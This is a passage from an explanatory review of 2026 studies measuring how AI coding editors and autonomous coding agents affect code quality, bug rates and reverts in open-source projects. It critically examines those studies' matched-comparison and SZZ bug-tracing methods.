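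The share of commits that fix bugs can mislead for the same reason. It rose from 9.6% to 16.9% in those repositories, mainly because other commits declined, and the average number of bug-fix commits per repository fell from 17.3 to 16.1. After accounting for each repository's earlier trend, Fang and colleagues found no reliable change in bug fixes, bug reports or failed automated checks.

### How the matched comparisons work

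Difference-in-differences uses similar projects that did not adopt a tool to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose an adopting project goes from 400 static-analysis warnings before adoption to 520 six months later, an increase of 30%, while similar projects without the tool go from 400 to 440 over the same months, an increase of 10%. The estimated effect is 120 − 40 = 80 additional warnings. Because projects vary so much in size, researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the comparison into a ratio of 1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18, or 18% more warnings than expected without the tool.

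To find similar projects, researchers use a project's age, popularity and recent activity to estimate its propensity score, the probability that it would adopt the tool in a given month. They then match each adopter with non-adopters that had nearly the same score.

Projects adopt AI coding tools at different times, which researchers call staggered adoption. This provides extra comparisons, because a project that adopts in March can serve as a non-adopter until then. But the traditional calculation, two-way fixed effects, also uses projects as comparisons after they have adopted. Suppose a tool increases a project's warnings by 5% every month. When a late adopter starts, its warnings begin rising at the same rate as an early adopter's, so comparing the two makes the tool appear to have no effect.

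The main studies of coding tools avoid this with a method by the economists Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess:

1. Take only the months in which a project did not have the tool. Fit a model that gives each project its own usual level and each calendar month a common effect, and that can adjust for factors such as the number of contributors.
2. Use the model to predict each adopter's figures for the months after adoption.
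3. Subtract the predictions from the actual figures and average the gaps.

The result depends on the parallel-trends assumption, that the adopters' figures would have followed the same trend as the comparison group's if nobody had adopted the tool. Researchers cannot observe this, so they check whether the two groups followed the same trend before adoption. That check cannot detect another change that begins at the same time as adoption. For example, if a team decides to rewrite its payment system and buys an AI coding tool to help, the rewrite would have produced a surge of new code anyway, but the method would attribute the whole surge to the tool.

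### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the code editor Cursor in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*. They found 806 GitHub repositories with at least 10 stars that contained a Cursor configuration file, and dated adoption from the first commit that touched such a file. Most of the repositories adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and half had three contributors or fewer. The researchers matched them with 1,380 repositories that used the same programming languages but never adopted Cursor, and followed both groups from January 2024 to August 2025. The final calculations used 801 adopters and 1,172 comparison repositories.

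They measured quality with SonarQube, a widely used static-analysis tool. It counts warnings and scores cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow. The score rises with every branch or loop, and rises faster when they are nested. Both measures are totals for the whole codebase, so they tend to grow with the project.

After adoption, projects added 28.6% more lines a month than expected, while the number of commits did not change significantly. Nearly all the extra output came early. Projects added 281% more lines than expected in the first month and 48% more in the second, and there was no significant gain after that. Warnings were 30.3% higher than expected on average and complexity was 41.6% higher, and both stayed up after the burst of new code had ended. (The paper's discussion section puts the rise in complexity at about 25%, but 41.6% is the figure in its results.)

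Most of the new warnings concerned tidiness. He et al. sorted a sample of 195,010 warnings into 20 categories and counted the new warnings per project each month. Warnings about naming conventions rose from 12 a month before adoption to 33 afterwards, and those about leftovers such as unused variables rose from 7 to 23. Logic errors rose only from 7.6 to 9.7. Security warnings more than doubled, but only from 1.8 to 3.8. These last two categories, the closest to real defects, made up less than 4% of the total increase. The sample has no comparison group, so it can't show that Cursor caused the shift. A 30% rise in warnings also doesn't mean a 30% rise in defects, though untidy code may lead to defects later, when somebody misreads it.

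The quality results also depend on the method of calculation. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other methods, and all three agreed that adopters wrote more code. They disagreed about quality:

| Method | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borusyak and colleagues (main results) | +28.6% | +30.3% | +41.6% |
| Two-way fixed effects | +82.7% | +18.5% | +26.0% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | +53.6% | −10.5% (not significant) | −3.8% (not significant) |

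Callaway and Sant'Anna's method estimates the effect separately for each month's group of adopters and then averages the results. Many of those groups had fewer than 100 repositories, and He and colleagues suggest that the method lacked the statistical power to detect an effect. Low power can't be the whole explanation, because the method's standard errors imply that warnings rose by at most about 14% and complexity by at most about 20%, both well below the main results. The methods also adjust for different things. Callaway and Sant'Anna's uses a project's characteristics from before adoption, while the other two also use characteristics that change afterwards, such as the number of contributors. He and colleagues had good reasons for choosing their main method, but they advise caution about the quality findings, and the 30% rise in warnings and 42% rise in complexity are less certain than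 the early burst of code.

Some projects with a configuration file may also have barely used Cursor, in which case the average understates its effect on the others. Many projects in both groups also used other AI tools. Among the adopters, 382 showed possible signs of one, usually GitHub's Copilot. The effects were larger among adopters without such signs, which suggests that the other tools reduced the measured effects. The study therefore compares Cursor with whatever developers were already using, which often included some AI.

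### Separating the size of a codebase from the speed of change

The rise in warnings could be a volume effect, a rate effect or both. To separate them, He and colleagues fitted a second model that relates each month's warnings to several things at once:

*log(warnings) = a × log(lines added this month) + b × log(codebase size) + c × (Cursor adopted) + d × log(last month's warnings) + other terms*

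Speed and quality can affect each other, since messy code slows people down. The model therefore uses lines added two and three months earlier to estimate the effect of lines added now, on the reasoning that this month's surprises cannot have influenced the past. It is a type of model that economists call the generalised method of moments. These were the main estimates:

| Coefficient | Effect on warnings | Effect on complexity |
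|---|---|---|
| Lines added this month (*a*) | 0.000 | −0.006 |
| Codebase size (*b*) | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| Cursor adopted (*c*) | −0.011 | 0.086 |

Neither coefficient for lines added is significant, and the margin of error is small. Doubling the lines added in a month would change warnings by no more than about 2% either way if the size of the codebase stayed the same. Warnings do increase with codebase size, but slightly less than proportionally (*b* = 0.845, where 1 would be proportional). A codebase that is 30% larger has about 25% more warnings (1.30^0.845 ≈ 1.25), which is about 4% fewer per line. Adopting Cursor made no significant difference to warnings beyond the effect of codebase size, so for warnings the model shows a volume effect and no rate effect.

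Complexity, by contrast, rises modestly per line of code. If a codebase grows by 30%, growth alone makes it about 25% more complex, and adoption multiplies the result by e^0.086 ≈ 1.09. Total complexity therefore rises by about 36%, and complexity per line by about 5%.

These results are evidence that frequent change is not harmful in itself, at least for the kinds of fault that SonarQube detects. They fit the older Windows data, in which changed lines seemed to introduce defects at a fairly steady rate. But static analysis is a weak way to detect mistakes caused by haste. If a rushed reviewer approves a shop function that charges postage on the wrong orders, the tool may give no warning because the code is otherwise tidy.

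He and colleagues conclude that much of the 30.3% rise in warnings came from the extra code, but this is hard to establish because they did not estimate the effect on codebase size. For size alone to explain the rise, adopters' codebases would have to be about 37% larger than expected. A young project could easily grow that much. A project with 10,000 lines that normally adds 2,000 a month would reach 14,000 in two months. With the average burst in its first two months using Cursor, and no deletions, it would reach about 20,600, or 47% more. The same burst would leave a project of 200,000 lines only 3% larger than expected.

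The matched comparison also lists lines of code among the factors it adjusts for. Taken literally, this means the 30.3% rise in warnings should already exclude any warnings that growth explains, which is hard to reconcile with the second model's finding that adoption has no effect on warnings at a given size. The second model also includes last month's warnings, so its coefficients describe the immediate effect of a change, and the eventual effect would be larger if warnings or complexity carry over from one month to the next. The second model gives fairly strong evidence that speed does no separate harm, but it remains uncertain how much of the rise in warnings came from more code and how much from worse code.

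The researchers also used the model to test the reverse effect, whether poor quality slows a project down. The coefficient of complexity on the next month's lines added was −0.718, and that of warnings was −0.588. Doubling a project's complexity should therefore cut its output by 39% (2^−0.718 ≈ 0.61), and doubling its warnings should cut it by 33%. The paper gives losses of 64.5% and 50.3%, which do not follow from these coefficients, but its estimates of how much quality would have to decline to cancel Cursor's benefit are consistent with them. Adoption multiplies lines added by about 2.8 in this model, so complexity would have to rise to 4.3 times its earlier level, or warnings to 5.9 times. Neither came close, so declining quality can't be the main reason the burst of output ended. The researchers suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

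### Autonomous agents, with and without earlier AI tools

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used nearly the same method to study agents that open their own pull requests. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a program such as Cursor for writing and testing code.) The study took its adopters from AIDev, the public dataset of agents' pull requests, and dated each project's adoption from its first agent pull request. Most of the projects adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025.

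The adopters fall into two groups. In 401 projects, agents were the first AI tool to leave a trace. Another 117 already had configuration files for Cursor, Copilot or a similar editor. The table shows how much each group differed from its own comparison projects after adoption, next to the results for Cursor.

| Outcome | Cursor adopters (He and colleagues) | Agents as first AI tool (Agarwal and colleagues) | Agents after AI editors (Agarwal and colleagues) |
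|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) | +36.3% | +3.1% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +76.6% | −6.3% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) | +7.9% (not significant) | −0.9% (not significant) |

In projects that adopted agents first, the gain in speed lasted. They added about three times as many lines as expected in the month of adoption, and were still adding at least 49% more six months later. How projects were selected may explain part of the difference from the Cursor results. Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with at least 10 agent pull requests, which left out those that tried an agent once and gave up. A project must be fairly active after adoption to reach 10 pull requests, and the comparison projects had no such requirement.

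Projects that already used AI editors gained almost nothing, and by the sixth month they were adding 61% fewer lines than expected. They may have made the easy gains already. They were also larger and busier, with a median of 740 pull requests compared with 122 in the other group, so their maintainers may have had less time to check what agents submitted. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, found signs of this in open-source projects, where AI-assisted contributions needed more revisions before maintainers merged them. Core developers also reviewed more pull requests and each made 164 fewer commits a year.

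Complexity rose by 43% in these projects although the amount of code written was no higher than expected, which suggests that added code was not the only cause.

- **Agents may write more complex code.** An agent might handle a special case by nesting another condition inside a function that a person would have reorganised. This would be a rate effect, in line with the 9% from the Cursor model, but much larger.
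- **Projects may have deleted less.** Lines added is a gross figure. If a project adds 1,000 lines a month and deletes 800, it grows by 200. If it deletes only 400, it grows three times as fast with no change in lines added. Khosravani and Mockus found that the median AI commit deletes fewer lines than the median human commit, which makes this plausible.
- **The rise may have started before the agents arrived.** In this group, complexity was already significantly higher than in the comparison projects two months before the first agent pull request. The AI editors may have caused that early rise, or the projects may have been on a different path from the start. Either way, the parallel-trends assumption is doubtful here.
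- **The estimates may be too imprecise.** The group had 117 adopters and only 73 comparison projects. The standard errors are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to a 36% rise in lines added, and with a rise in complexity of anywhere between 14% and 79%.

The last of these weakens the contrast between flat output and rising complexity. The study may have been too small to detect a moderate increase in output, which could account for some of the rise in complexity, though probably not all of it. Complexity also rose in the larger group, where the estimates are more precise, and in the Cursor study. Those results are better evidence than that contrast that AI tools make codebases harder to follow.

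Warnings rise by about 18% in both groups, but the increase is statistically significant only in projects where agents were the first AI tools. The estimate for the smaller group, projects with earlier AI tools, is less precise, so the results do not show that these projects avoided the increase.

### Projects that write instructions for their agents

An average increase can hide large differences between teams. Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, written in a simple text format called Markdown, may contain rules such as "always use named constants" or instructions for the agent to run certain checks before finishing. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, asked whether quality declines less in projects with such files. They reused the data on agent adoption and sorted 509 of the 518 adopters by the files they had committed by November 2025. Of these,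 236 had committed no configuration or instructions for AI tools.

They made their main comparison among projects whose first AI tool was an agent:

| Change after adopting agents | No committed instructions (214 projects) | Committed instructions (182 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Duplicated lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits | +37.6% | +27.5% |
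| Lines added | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Complexity rose about half as much in the projects with instructions as in those without, even though the projects with instructions added more code. If the instructions caused the difference, writing a few pages of text would be a very easy way to limit the increase.

The evidence for that is weak, however, because the estimates are imprecise. If the two groups' errors are independent, the gap in complexity is only about 1.3 times its standard error, and chance alone could produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. The gap in warnings is even smaller relative to its standard error.

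The timing also doesn't support a causal claim, because fewer than 4% of the projects with instructions in this comparison had committed them before adopting agents. Some teams may have written instructions because quality was already slipping, which would lead the study to understate the benefit of instructions. But teams that are pleased with their agents are also more likely to keep using them and to write instructions for them, which would lead the study to overstate it.

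Projects with instructions differ in other ways. Across all 509 projects, the median project with instructions had 174 stars and 389 pull requests, 39 of them by agents. The median project without them had 55 stars and 87 pull requests, 23 of them by agents. Agents seem to have done a smaller share of the work in the projects with instructions, roughly a tenth of pull requests versus a quarter, which might limit the rise in complexity whatever the instructions said. Teams that write instructions may also review code more strictly or use better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did not adjust for the number of agent pull requests, and they present their results as hypotheses to test.

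A simple way to find out would be a randomised trial in which researchers give instruction files to half of a set of projects that are about to adopt agents. They would also need to vary the files' contents, because the current data record only whether a file exists. In a separate sample of company repositories, teams committed 74% of such files once and never changed them, so many may be out of date.

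### A replication with Java projects

The three studies above have many researchers in common, and all three measure quality with SonarQube. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) is an independent study that instead counts architectural smells, which are flaws in how the parts of a program depend on each other. For example, if a billing module and a customer module rely on each other, nobody can safely change one without checking the other. The study followed 74 Java projects that adopted AI agents and 77 matched projects for 13 months each, using the same method by Borusyak and colleagues.

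Adopters' codebases grew 12.8% larger than expected, but the number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%, not significant). Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%. The projects had about as many structural flaws as before, spread over more code, so the lower density doesn't show that agents improve a program's structure. The invented example of padded code illustrated the same problem with defect density. Larsen and Moghaddam recommend that studies of AI tools always report the raw count and code size along with any density.

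The Java study also compares its result with the Cursor study, in which warnings rose by 30% and lines added by 28.6%, and concludes that code in the Cursor projects got worse per line. But the two percentages can't be divided to give a change per line, because the 28.6% is the increase in lines added each month, while the warnings are a total for the whole codebase. The 12.8% growth of the Java projects is a more suitable figure. If the Cursor model's coefficient for codebase size applied to them, a codebase 12.8% larger would have about 11% more warnings, well short of 30%. However, the Java projects were older than the typical Cursor adopter, and a burst of new code makes less difference to an older project.

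Within the margin of error, the smell count could have risen by as much as 11%, nearly in proportion to the growth in code. The analysis tool also failed on some projects, especially the largest, and the researchers lost 29 of the original 180. Under the worst assumptions about the missing projects, the fall in density is no longer significant. Still, the study found no sign that agents damage the overall structure of an established program within six months. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest, but did not test, that agents may write convoluted functions while leaving the connections between modules alone. This would reconcile their result with the rising complexity in the other studies.

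The study also shows how to allow for comparison projects that use AI themselves. Eight of the original 90 (8.9%) showed signs of AI tools during the study. If the tools affected those projects as much as the adopters, the comparison group would pick up 8.9% of the effect, leaving an observed difference of only 91.1% of the true one. Dividing by 0.911 changes the estimated fall in density from 6.7% to 7.4%. If a quarter of the comparison projects used AI, a true effect of 20% would appear as about 15%. The correction assumes that these projects started using AI during the study. If a project had used it all along, its baseline would already include the effect, so it would cause much less distortion.

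### Does heavier use do more harm?

If AI tools cause the decline in quality, projects that use them more should usually decline further. The best evidence on this comes from the Cursor study, in which He and colleagues repeated their analysis on 379 projects where the people who edited the Cursor configuration had made at least 80% of all commits. Warnings and complexity rose more in these projects than in the full sample. They also rose more in months when somebody changed the configuration file, and in those months the gain in speed did not disappear.

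Those subsets are an imperfect test of the intensity of Cursor use. Projects in which Cursor users make most of the commits tend to have very few contributors, and may have less review. Any month in which somebody edits the configuration file is also a month of activity on the project, so the persistent gain in speed may partly reflect which months the researchers selected. To check whether inactive projects were distorting the main results, they counted only months with at least 10 commits and found similar but weaker effects.

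In the Java study, Larsen and Moghaddam found no significant relationship between the intensity of AI use and the change in smell density. The number of smells had not risen, so there was little harm that intensity could have explained. Agarwal and colleagues could not measure how heavily each project used its agents. None of the matched studies has yet examined whether projects have more defects later when agents write a larger share of their code.

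The date on which a project adopts a tool is also a poor guide to later use. Fang and colleagues counted a commit as AI-related if it contained a saved conversation with the tool. By that measure, 33% of a repository's commits were AI-related in the first month after adoption, falling to 16% by the sixth month and 4% by the twelfth. Some of that decline may only mean that developers stopped saving their conversations. But if use does fade, a study that treats every month after adoption alike will underestimate the tool's effect when people use it.

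*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) avoids this problem by examining 302,600 individual AI-authored commits, but it lacks a comparison with matched projects. It is also unclear whether the results of the matched comparisons apply to newer tools, since the Cursor adopters started in 2024 and early 2025, and most of the agent adopters had started by the summer of 2025. Within the Cursor sample, the quality effects appear slightly weaker among projects that adopted the editor after it gained its agent, which could reflect better models or a different mix of projects.

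Repeating these studies with current agents will be difficult because new projects without agents have become scarce. Robbes and colleagues also found that agents had built many new projects almost entirely. Researchers will probably have to compare projects in which agents write most of the code with projects in which they write little.

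## Tracing bugs back to changes written by agents

Warnings and complexity scores identify code that might cause trouble. To find out whether it does, researchers track individual changes and check whether they later needed fixing. The 2026 studies that do this disagree. Two found that agents' changes lead to bugs no more often than people's, and perhaps less often, while two others found that agents' changes need fixing about one and a half times as often. Much of the disagreement seems to come from which fixes the researchers counted and which projects stayed in their samples.

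### Two studies that found no extra bugs

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python repositories up to 20 November 2025, including 9,428 opened by five agents. They split the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal stages. From each stage they drew equal numbers of merged agent and human pull requests, for a total of 2,275 each. They then ran SZZ, which traces a bug fix back to the commits that last touched the repaired lines, and counted the pull requests that contained at least one bug-inducing commit.

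The share of pull requests containing a bug-inducing commit was lower for agents than for people in all four stages, but the difference was significant only in the last (p = 0.021). Cramér's V there was 0.068, which is negligible by convention, though that label may mislead. If 10% of pull requests in that stage contained a bug-inducing commit, a V of 0.068 would mean about 8% for agents and 12% for people. Testing the stages separately also understates the evidence, because all four differences point the same way. Roughly combining the four p-values gives about 0.005, so the agents' lower rate in this sample is probably not due to chance.

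Khosravani and Mockus ran a cruder test on far more data, over 60 million bug-fix commits. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. If an agent makes 30% of a project's commits and is as likely as anyone to cause bugs, its commits should come just before about 30% of the fixes. Claude Code's commits came just before fixes only a third as often as expected from its share of commits. The table also covers OpenHands, an open-source agent, and Aider, an open-source tool that programmers run from the command line.

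| | Claude Code | OpenHands | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits just before a human bug fix, relative to the agent's share of commits | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Commits later reverted, agent vs people | 1.1% vs 1.6% | 1.38% vs 1.03% | 0.17% vs 0.90% |
| Commits that fix bugs, agent vs people | 55.4% vs 41.8% | 48.2% vs 35.9% | 37.6% vs 30.0% |
| Median change in a project's share of bug-fix commits after adoption | +9.9 points | +2.3 points | −0.4 points |

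Khosravani and Mockus checked their shortcut against line-by-line tracing on 357 pairs of a fix and a file. The two methods agreed on whether the bug came from an agent or a human 99% of the time. But line-by-line tracing attributed only 1.1% of the pairs (about four) to an agent, so always choosing "human" would have agreed just as often. They call these ratios the weakest of their quality evidence because their archive lacks between 15% and 46% of the later commits, so the commit it lists before a fix is often not the one that actually came before it.

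### Two studies that found more repairs

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied merged pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars. For each one, they searched the next 30 days for another pull request that was labelled a fix and changed at least one of the same files, ignoring files such as changelogs that nearly every change touches. Two of the researchers read 50 of these pairs to decide whether the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the remaining pairs. One researcher re-checked a sample of the model's verdicts and found that 90% of the fixes it had confirmed were genuine.

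Over the same months, 20.9% of agent pull requests and 14.7% of human ones had a candidate fix. A fix was confirmed for 3.68% of the agents' pull requests (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% of the people's (95 of 4,063), a difference of about one extra confirmed fix for every 75 merged pull requests. Within the same repositories, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Roughly five in six candidates were false alarms, even though each was a fix to the same file within a month. The test by Khosravani and Mockus links fixes to earlier changes in much the same way.

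Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, studied 182 repositories with regular agent contributions. They tracked each line of code added between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later commit changed or removed it, and sorted those later commits by purpose, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or tidying up. After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed or removed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. After accounting for the repository and the type of file, bug-fixing commits changed or removed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate, with a confidence interval from 6% to 116%.

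This is a difference in the rate per line, so it can't come merely from agents writing more code. It may still overstate the difference in bugs, because the measure counts every line that a fix touches. A person might repair a function by changing one line, while an agent might rewrite all 20, and the same bug would count 20 times. Robbes and colleagues found that AI-assisted commits delete more code than people's do, and agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines in this sample.

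The study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues has a bias in the same direction because they looked for repairs only among pull requests. A maintainer may commit a correction directly after merging, which the study would not count, while an agent that works through pull requests usually opens another one. The researchers also did not adjust the 1.62 figure for the size or purpose of the change. New features may need more repairs, and they made up 43.0% of agents' pull requests and 29.4% of people's in the task labels that Khosravani and Mockus took from AIDev, the dataset behind this study.

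Agents also speed up all the work that follows a merge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that in the week after an AI-labelled pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after their other pull requests, and 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. The study used new features as a placebo because defects should not lead to more of them. It concluded that these developers were busier in general, but not disproportionately so with fixes. The candidate fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?* may likewise reflect more activity rather than more defects. The confirmed fixes should be much less affected, because the researchers asked whether each one repaired the earlier change.

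Another 2026 study, *Will It Survive?*, found a smaller difference. Of the commits that modified agents' code, 35.6% were corrective, compared with 32.5% for people's code. These percentages don't account for how often each kind of code was modified, so they can't settle whether agents' code needs more repairs.

### Why the results disagree

A study that counts only fixes made by people would miss most of the repaired bugs in agents' code but few of those in people's code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues recorded who made each confirmed fix. The agent that wrote the code made 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work, a person made 27.4% and another agent made 3.0%. People made 89.1% of the fixes to human pull requests.

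This alone could produce a ratio as low as Claude Code's. Suppose an agent makes 10% of a project's commits and is exactly as likely as a person to introduce a bug. Among the bugs that people fix, the agent's share would be

*(0.1 × 0.274) ÷ (0.1 × 0.274 + 0.9 × 0.891) ≈ 3.3%,*

which is a third of its 10% share of commits. Claude Code's ratio was 0.33. The match is partly luck, because most of the confirmed fixes concern Codex and Devin, and only two concern Claude Code. If people make half of the fixes to agents' code, which is closer to what Xia and Miller found, the ratio would be about 0.59, slightly above Aider's. Either way, the low ratios are weak evidence that agents write safer code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues do not have this problem because they counted fixes by anyone.

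Agents and people also tend to work in different parts of the code. In Xia and Miller's data, the average project had about 170 agent commits and 1,861 human ones, yet agents made nearly half of all later changes to agents' lines. If an agent builds a new module that people rarely open, few human fixes will follow the agent's commits, however many bugs the module has. This further lowers Khosravani and Mockus's ratios.

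Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, which is a fair way to compare defect rates but can't show whether a project has more bugs in total. To get equal numbers, they cut the larger group down to the size of the smaller one, which left out more than two-thirds of the agents' 7,293 merged pull requests. Nearly all of those left out must have come from projects or stages in which agents had more merged pull requests than people did. If a high volume of agent changes overloads reviewers and raises the defect rate, it would do so in those projects, so the study would make agents look safer than they are.

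Review before merging has a similar effect. Maintainers merged about 77% of the agents' pull requests in that dataset and about 85% of people's. They merged only 38% of Devin's. The comparison therefore leaves out rejected pull requests, which made up a larger share of the agents' work. Merged pull requests are the right group for estimating how many bugs reach a project, but they make the agents look like better programmers than they are, and they don't account for the effort maintainers spend rejecting the others.

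Differences in task difficulty could bias the comparison in either direction. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues sorted agents' pull requests into 24 types of work, and the most common were documentation, tests and updates to dependencies (outside code that a project relies on). Correcting a manual, for example, cannot crash a program. They matched the human pull requests by project and stage, but not by type of work, so easier tasks may explain some of the agents' advantage.

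*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (2026) found potential breaking changes, such as removing a function that other programs call, in 3.45% of agents' patches and 7.40% of people's. Agents may be more careful, or developers may keep such work for themselves. By contrast, agents that commit directly spend more of their time on bug fixes, which several older studies found were more likely than other changes to need another fix.

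People have had less time to find the bugs in recent code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues drew both groups from the same stages of the same projects, so this lowers both bug rates and hardly affects the gap between them. It does affect their finding that the agents' bug rate fell significantly between the second and third stages. They suggest that the agents and their users were improving, but the measured rate would have fallen anyway because the later changes had less time before data collection ended. In the data of Khosravani and Mockus, the agents' commits come from the last part of the record, so more of their bugs had not yet been found, which makes agents look safer. The two studies that found more repairs avoid most of this problem. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed every pull request for a full 30 days, and Xia and Miller used survival analysis, which compares lines only for as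 long as each was observed.

### How SZZ treats agents' code

The version of SZZ that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 in an earlier evaluation. About six in ten of the commits it flags did not introduce a bug, and it misses a third of those that did. If these errors affect agents and people equally, the measured difference between them will be smaller than the real one. Suppose 10% of people's changes and 15% of agents' changes introduce a bug. SZZ finds two thirds of them, or 6.7% and 10% of all changes. At a precision of 0.39, it also wrongly flags about 10.5% of changes in each group. The measured rates would be about 17% and 20.5%, so agents that were 50% more likely to introduce a bug would appear only about 20% more likely.

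The errors probably aren't equal, because agents make different mistakes and write different commit messages. Most of the biases involved have a clear direction:

- **Missing checks make agents look safer.** SZZ misses fixes that only add code, and forgotten special cases usually need that kind of fix. They were among the two most common types in a study by Tambon and colleagues of 333 bugs in Python code from earlier models, which Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite.
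- **Long commit messages make agents look worse.** Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified bug fixes by keyword, which can mistake an agent's wordy message for a fix. Because agents often return to code that agents wrote, SZZ would tend to blame an earlier agent commit for the imaginary bug.
- **Large rewrites make agents look worse**, because they shift the blame for old bugs to the agent.
- **Some refinements of SZZ favour one suspect by design.** Risse and Böhme describe two that reduce the list of suspects to one commit. L-SZZ keeps the commit that changed the most lines, and R-SZZ keeps the most recent. L-SZZ would blame agents wherever their commits are larger, and it would create a link between size and bugs even if none existed. R-SZZ would blame whoever edited the code last, which in a project that has just adopted agents is increasingly an agent.

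The combined effect of these errors is unclear because nobody has measured any of them on agents' code. Researchers could measure them by tracing a few hundred bugs by hand, half of them in code that agents had worked on, and comparing SZZ's errors in the two halves.

### Reverts

Reverting a change is the clearest sign that developers regret merging it, but the two studies that counted reverts reached quite different results. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted Claude Code's and Aider's commits less often than people's, and OpenHands's more often. They suggest that OpenHands's commits are reverted more because it is used heavily in new projects, where people commit more experiments. Kraishan (2026, *Not All Agents Are Equal*) followed merged pull requests from AIDev for 90 days and looked for reverts that touched the file that each pull request had changed most.

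| Author | Pull requests with a revert within 90 days | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5% | 52 |
| Codex | 6.1% | 63 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 61 |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 76 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 495 |

Only Codex and Devin differ significantly from people. The human rate of 11.5% is about ten times the rates of 0.9% to 1.6% that Khosravani and Mockus found. Some of the difference arises because a pull request can contain several commits. Kraishan's method also counts a revert of any change to the file, so a harmless edit to a frequently edited file can look like a failure. The measure probably reflects how often the files are edited as well as the quality of the changes.

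Codex's low revert rate may also partly reflect which repositories were counted. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories that also had agent pull requests, and all five agents together had 9,750 pull requests there. But the revert rate for Codex was calculated from 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from repositories with no human comparison. If those projects were less active, Codex would have fewer reverts for that reason alone. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also used AIDev, but found that Codex had the highest rate of confirmed fixes among the five agents, at 5.5%, compared with 3.7% for Devin. Developers may repair Codex's mistakes with a further change instead of reverting the original, in which case a low revert rate would be a poor measure of how many mistakes there were.

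### Two readings of a rise in bug fixes

After projects adopted Claude Code, the share of their commits that fixed bugs rose by a median of 9.9 percentage points, and it rose in 18 of the 20 projects that Khosravani and Mockus examined. Claude Code may have introduced more bugs that needed fixing, or developers may have used it to fix existing bugs, which could raise the share of fixes while the software improved. Khosravani and Mockus favour the second explanation because Claude Code's own commits were fixes more often than people's were and rarely came just before a human fix.

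In the table above, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits were fixes, compared with 41.8% of people's commits in the same projects, a gap of 13.6 points. If the share of fixes in people's commits stayed the same as before, Claude Code would have had to make nearly three quarters of all commits after adoption (9.9 ÷ 13.6) to raise the overall share of fixes by 9.9 points. That is possible in a small project. Where it made fewer, people must also have spent more of their commits on fixes, which suggests that there were more bugs to fix. The calculation is approximate because the 20 projects may differ from the wider set behind the two percentages, and because Claude Code's long commit messages inflate its share of fixes.

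Xia and Miller found that when the share of a project's code written by agents was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit in the following month was a fix were about 9% higher. Looking at human commits alone is more informative because people would have fewer fixes left to make if agents were merely taking over the repair work. The effect is modest. If 30% of human commits are normally fixes, it would raise the share to about 32%.

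This supports the view that agents create some extra repair work, but other explanations are possible. The model adjusts for the number of commits and for each project's usual level of fixing, but not for the calendar month. If agents' share of the code and the share of fixes both rose during the year for unrelated reasons, the model would still show a link between them. Unlabelled agents probably also wrote some of the commits counted as human.

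### Does risk still rise with size?

Older studies of human code found that larger changes were more likely to introduce a defect. It is hard to tell whether this holds for agents, partly because agents differ so much in the size of their changes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no significant difference in lines changed between agents' and people's pull requests in their balanced sample (p = 0.296). But a random Claude Code or Devin pull request was larger than a random human one about 64% of the time, while Copilot's and Codex's tended to be smaller. The researchers reported bug rates only for all agents together, so Claude Code's and Devin's larger changes may have been riskier without the results showing it.

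Khosravani and Mockus report a median size of 52 lines for agent commits and 28 for human ones, based on 41 OpenHands commits and 58 human commits. The average agent commit was 8.1 times the size of the average human one, mainly because of extreme cases such as a commit that added 143,802 lines. About 34% of the agent commits and 24% of the human ones added more than 100 lines, which is 14 commits in each group. OpenHands was also the only one of the three agents they studied with a higher revert rate than people. That fits the older pattern, but one agent with a small sample of commit sizes is weak evidence.

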